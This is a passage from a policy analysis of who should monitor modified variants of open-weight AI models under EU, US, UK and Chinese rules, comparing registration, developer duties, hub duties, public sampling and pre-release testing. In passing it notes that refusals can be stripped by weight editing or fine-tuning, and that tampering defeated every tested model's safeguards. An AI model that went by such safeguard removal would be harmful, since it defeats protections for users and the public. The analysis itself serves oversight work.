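Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, had further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's. Meta did part of that training to produce Code Llama, and Llemma's makers did the rest. A long chain of modifications can change a model greatly even if no single modification reaches a third of the original model's training.

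Computation is also a poor guide to whether a variant has lost its safeguards, because someone can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without any training. The one-third test is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission could therefore argue that such an edit significantly changes the systemic risk of a powerful model, though nothing in the FAQ suggests that it plans to.

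Merged models fit the rules badly for a different reason. To decide whether a merged model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, its maker must count the computation used to train its parent models. Two separately trained parents with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations each would total 1.26 × 10²⁵, although averaging their weights might take only minutes. The Commission probably didn't intend to give hobbyists the duties of a frontier laboratory, but the guidelines don't clearly rule it out.

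Many hobbyists may fall outside the Act, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

Responsibility for a variant below the threshold is much less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider is responsible, even if it had no part in the change. Orrick makes an exception for variants marketed under the modifier's own name or trademark. Nearly every variant on a hub appears under its uploader's account name, so this exception could cover most of them.

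The guidelines give some reason to doubt Orrick's reading. They treat later development as part of the same model's life cycle only if it is done by the provider or on the provider's behalf. But if the original provider can't be expected to foresee the effects of very large changes, it presumably should foresee those of small ones, such as the removal of refusals. The provider would then have a duty to prepare for variants before release, but not to track each one afterwards.

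### What the EU expects of developers after release

Providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing them after release. They can show they comply by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under that chapter, developers should carry out "appropriate" monitoring and consider methods such as bug bounties, incident reporting forms, collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use.

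Nothing in that list requires a developer to count its model's variants or test any of them. A developer could plausibly comply by reading forums and following up on reports.

The Code is more demanding about safeguards, which should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Open-weight developers will find this hard, since tampering defeated the safeguards of every model in TamperBench. The Code does accept other measures, such as filtering the training data or delaying the release of the weights. Its requirements for protecting a model against theft end once the weights are public.

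Developers normally also have to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. If a company has already made a version without refusals for its own tests, these evaluators could use it to estimate what other people's variants can do.

Few companies have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

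Developers of smaller open-source models need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if they meet the Act's conditions. They can verify users' identities and add proportionate safety restrictions to their licences without losing their exemption from the Act's other duties.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to recall them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

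The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that one set of questions covered external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The recipients' answers might show what open-weight developers do about variants, but the Commission has not said which companies it asked.

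A newer rule applies regardless of how much computation a modifier uses. Amendments adopted in 2026 ban AI systems that are intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists the ban among nine prohibited practices.

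The ban covers AI systems, so it applies more clearly to an image editor that runs in a web browser than to an adapter offered as a file. If the ban applies to the demos on Hugging Face, the image editors that undressed a person in AI Forensics' tests would now need safeguards or have to leave the EU market. The person who built each demo, rather than Hugging Face, might be responsible.

Hubs have some duties under other EU laws. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires hosting companies to provide a way to report illegal material. That helps with sexual deepfakes, but a language model that has stopped refusing requests is not necessarily illegal.

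### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

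This recommendation was addressed to the government, so it gave developers and hubs no new duties. The NTIA wrote the report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No ordinary fine-tune would approach that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration encouraged open-weight models in its AI Action Plan, while asking a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

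Such evaluations can meet part of the NTIA's recommendation, but they concentrate on original models. The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3, for example, tested the version that Moonshot hosted. Soares reports that some US lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" to suspend models in an emergency, but the switch would not affect downloaded copies.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes advice but, according to the EU Code's drafters, has no regulation to enforce. The institute thinks tools for tracing a model's origin will be useful even though people can evade them with some effort. It sees the main obstacle to adoption as getting the tools built into the platforms that distribute models. Those platforms are therefore an obvious place to start, although they are not obliged to follow the institute's advice.

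A Chinese standards committee, TC260, addresses hubs more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, its AI safety framework recommends that model developers and open-source communities write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. The Chinese government also regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, as Sokhansanj noted, so Chinese hubs face binding controls too.

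### Five regimes compared

A government could make the variants' makers, the original developer, the hubs or a public body responsible for monitoring variants. Alternatively, it could rely on tests before release. The table compares these options, using the costs from the sampling programme for 10,000 variants.

| Regime | Variants covered | Use covered | Cost and who pays | Evasion | Effect on open research |
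|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of every variant | Public ones whose makers comply | Most downloads, if popular accounts comply | A little per variant; makers pay | Don't register, or name a false parent | Paperwork for every experiment |
| Duties on the original developer | Those it can find in its own family | Most downloads in that family | About $350,000 per 10,000 variants; the developer pays | Hide the parent | May discourage open releases |
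| Duties on hubs | All public uploads on those hubs | Downloads from those hubs | About $1 million a year for short tests of new uploads, plus staff; the hub pays | Use another host | Small if automatic, apart from mistaken removals |
| Public sampling and testing | Few in depth, with estimates for the rest | Most downloads, if it tests popular variants | About $350,000 per 10,000 variants, plus staff; taxpayers pay | Stay off public hubs | Very small |
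| Testing before release only | All, but only through a forecast | All, including offline use | Perhaps millions per model; the developer pays | Use better methods than the testers | None for modifiers, but some models may stay closed |

Registration would give testers a more complete list of variants, with the parent model and a responsible person for each. It would also create a lot of work for people who pose little risk. If each registration took 15 minutes, registering the roughly 2,500 models uploaded to Hugging Face every day would take their makers 625 hours. Someone who wanted to distribute a dangerous variant could leave it unregistered, or upload it anonymously from another country.

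A registration duty could instead apply once a model reaches a certain number of downloads. Downloads are so concentrated that Hugging Face would need only about 44,000 registrations to cover nearly all of them. Uploaders could stay below the threshold by spreading a model's downloads across several copies, so Hugging Face would have to recognise copies.

Toh and Jain propose a user registration scheme in which public bodies would assign models to three tiers. Anyone could download simple teaching models, researchers would have to register to get stronger ones, and the weights of the most capable models would not be public. The scheme could prevent dangerous variants of future models, but not of frontier models whose weights people already have.

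Toh and Jain's proposal might also restrict more research than they intend. They would give a model the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier, if testers showed that its safeguards could be removed. Applied strictly, this rule could leave few models in the freely available tier, because tampering works on small models too.

Holding the original developer responsible makes sense because it knows the model, already has tests for it and may profit from its popularity. There are also so few large developers that regulators could check whether each one was doing the monitoring. The EU's Code uses a mild version of this approach. Under a stricter version, a developer's costs would grow with the number of people who build on its model. At the rate in the table, monitoring Qwen's 151,448 known derivatives would cost about $5.3 million a year. Alibaba could afford that, but a non-profit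 developer with a popular model might stop publishing weights.

A developer that finds a faulty variant has to rely on the uploader or the hub to act. Casper and colleagues write that responsibility for harm becomes harder to establish when many parties, often in different countries, have modified a model. It would be unfair to punish IBM for a backdoor that someone added to a fourth-generation descendant of Granite, but it could be reasonable to require IBM to warn other makers about faults in its own release.

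Hubs hold the model files and can remove them. Tse and colleagues expect access controls, identity checks and usage monitoring to shift to platforms and to the companies that run models, because developers no longer control access. A hub could automate much of the work. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting the weights of 2,500 new uploads a day would take about four machines, though current tools cover only some kinds of model.

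The main objection to regulating hubs is that uploaders can move to other hosts, as they did after Civitai's ban. A law that covered only Hugging Face might send the most dangerous variants to hosts that do no checks, where testers would also have more trouble finding them. The law could still reduce use of these variants, but it would also give a private company more power over what researchers may publish. That is a good reason to require an appeal process and published criteria for removal.

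A public body would have less commercial reason than a hub or a developer to overlook faults in popular models. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify each model's tier. The same bodies could test samples of variants, and would need little new legal authority to do so because anyone can download a public variant. The EU's AI Office could begin testing without first proving that a variant's maker is a provider.

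Sampling is much better at measuring a problem than at finding every case of it, as the programme for 10,000 variants showed. A public body would also need a hub's cooperation to remove the faulty variants it found. Staffing may be harder than paying for computation. The EU Code's drafters wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

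Testing only before release places the smallest burden on hubs and on the people who modify models, and it is the only regime in the table that provides any information about variants on private computers. But Tse and colleagues want monitoring after release as well. Toh and Jain's objection to relying on tests of the parent model is strongest for backdoors, accidental loss of safeguards, and harms that developers don't test for.

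Duties on large hubs would probably cover the most use of variants for the money. They would work better if a public body tested a random sample of the variants a hub had approved. The worst-case test would remain the developer's job, since only the developer can do it before the weights are public.

### Dividing the work

Tse and colleagues recommend dividing the work in a similar way. They published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026.

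| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Assess risks before release, test for tampering, publish documentation, prepare for emergencies |
| Modifier | Set up internal checks suited to the changes it makes |
| Hosting platform | Control access, check identities where necessary, help outsiders inspect models |
| Company using the model | Monitor its own service and manage the risks there |

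The amount of work would depend on how capable the original model was. A model that exceeded the best closed models would need outside audits and continuous monitoring after release. A model at about their level would need standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. Tse and colleagues think simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community are enough for models well below the frontier.

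This would spare most hobbyists from burdensome rules. It is less suitable for harms that don't depend on frontier capability. An old image generator can make sexual deepfakes, and a small medical model can give a patient dangerous advice.

The framework also leaves open who is accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after its release. Each party could do its own part and still assume that another would deal with a faulty variant. For example, a hub might leave testing to the modifier, while the modifier relies on the developer's original results.

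The framework is voluntary, and one of its two publishers, Z.AI, develops open-weight models. Its advice is useful for showing what at least one large developer considers practical. A regulator that adopted the same division would need to add deadlines and name who must act when a test fails.

### A shared record for each family

These parties would also need a shared record, so that a hospital using a fourth-generation variant could see what testers had found in the models it was derived from. The closest detailed proposal is Data and Impact Accounting, which Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) suggested in January in *Position*. Under this system, developers and modifiers would record the carbon emissions and water use of every model in a family.

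Each model's page would list its parent model, the training hardware, the training time and an estimate of the electricity's carbon intensity. Training software would fill in much of this automatically. A public registry, which a hub such as Hugging Face could host, would then add up the figures for each family. Taking part would be voluntary. Raza and colleagues hope that large laboratories will go first, that common software will make reporting easier, and that badges on model pages will encourage everyone else.

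Their own example shows how badly people need such records. Raza and colleagues estimate that 146 derivatives of Llama 3 together used between half and three times as much computation as the original training, which took 7.7 million processor-hours. They also put the most expensive derivative at 500 hours. Even if all 146 had cost that much, the total would be only

146 × 500 = 73,000 hours

or less than 1% of the original. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 hours each. The figure of 146 also matches the number of variants that Laufer and colleagues found for Granite 3.1, so it may describe the wrong family. Llama 3 almost certainly has many more variants than that, but nobody can calculate their total cost from the information now available.

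A safety version could use the same structure but list the exact parent model and revision, the kind of change, a weight fingerprint, the test results and a way to contact the maker. Each result would have to include the name of the test and the revision it applied to.

Voluntary reporting would probably work less well for safety than for energy. Software can measure electricity during training, but someone has to run a safety test afterwards. Makers who weakened a model's safeguards by accident would usually not know they had anything to report. A hub could itself record each variant's parent model and its results on a short refusal test, then let outside testers add their findings. If a tester later found a fault in the parent, the hub could use these records to notify the makers of every listed descendant.
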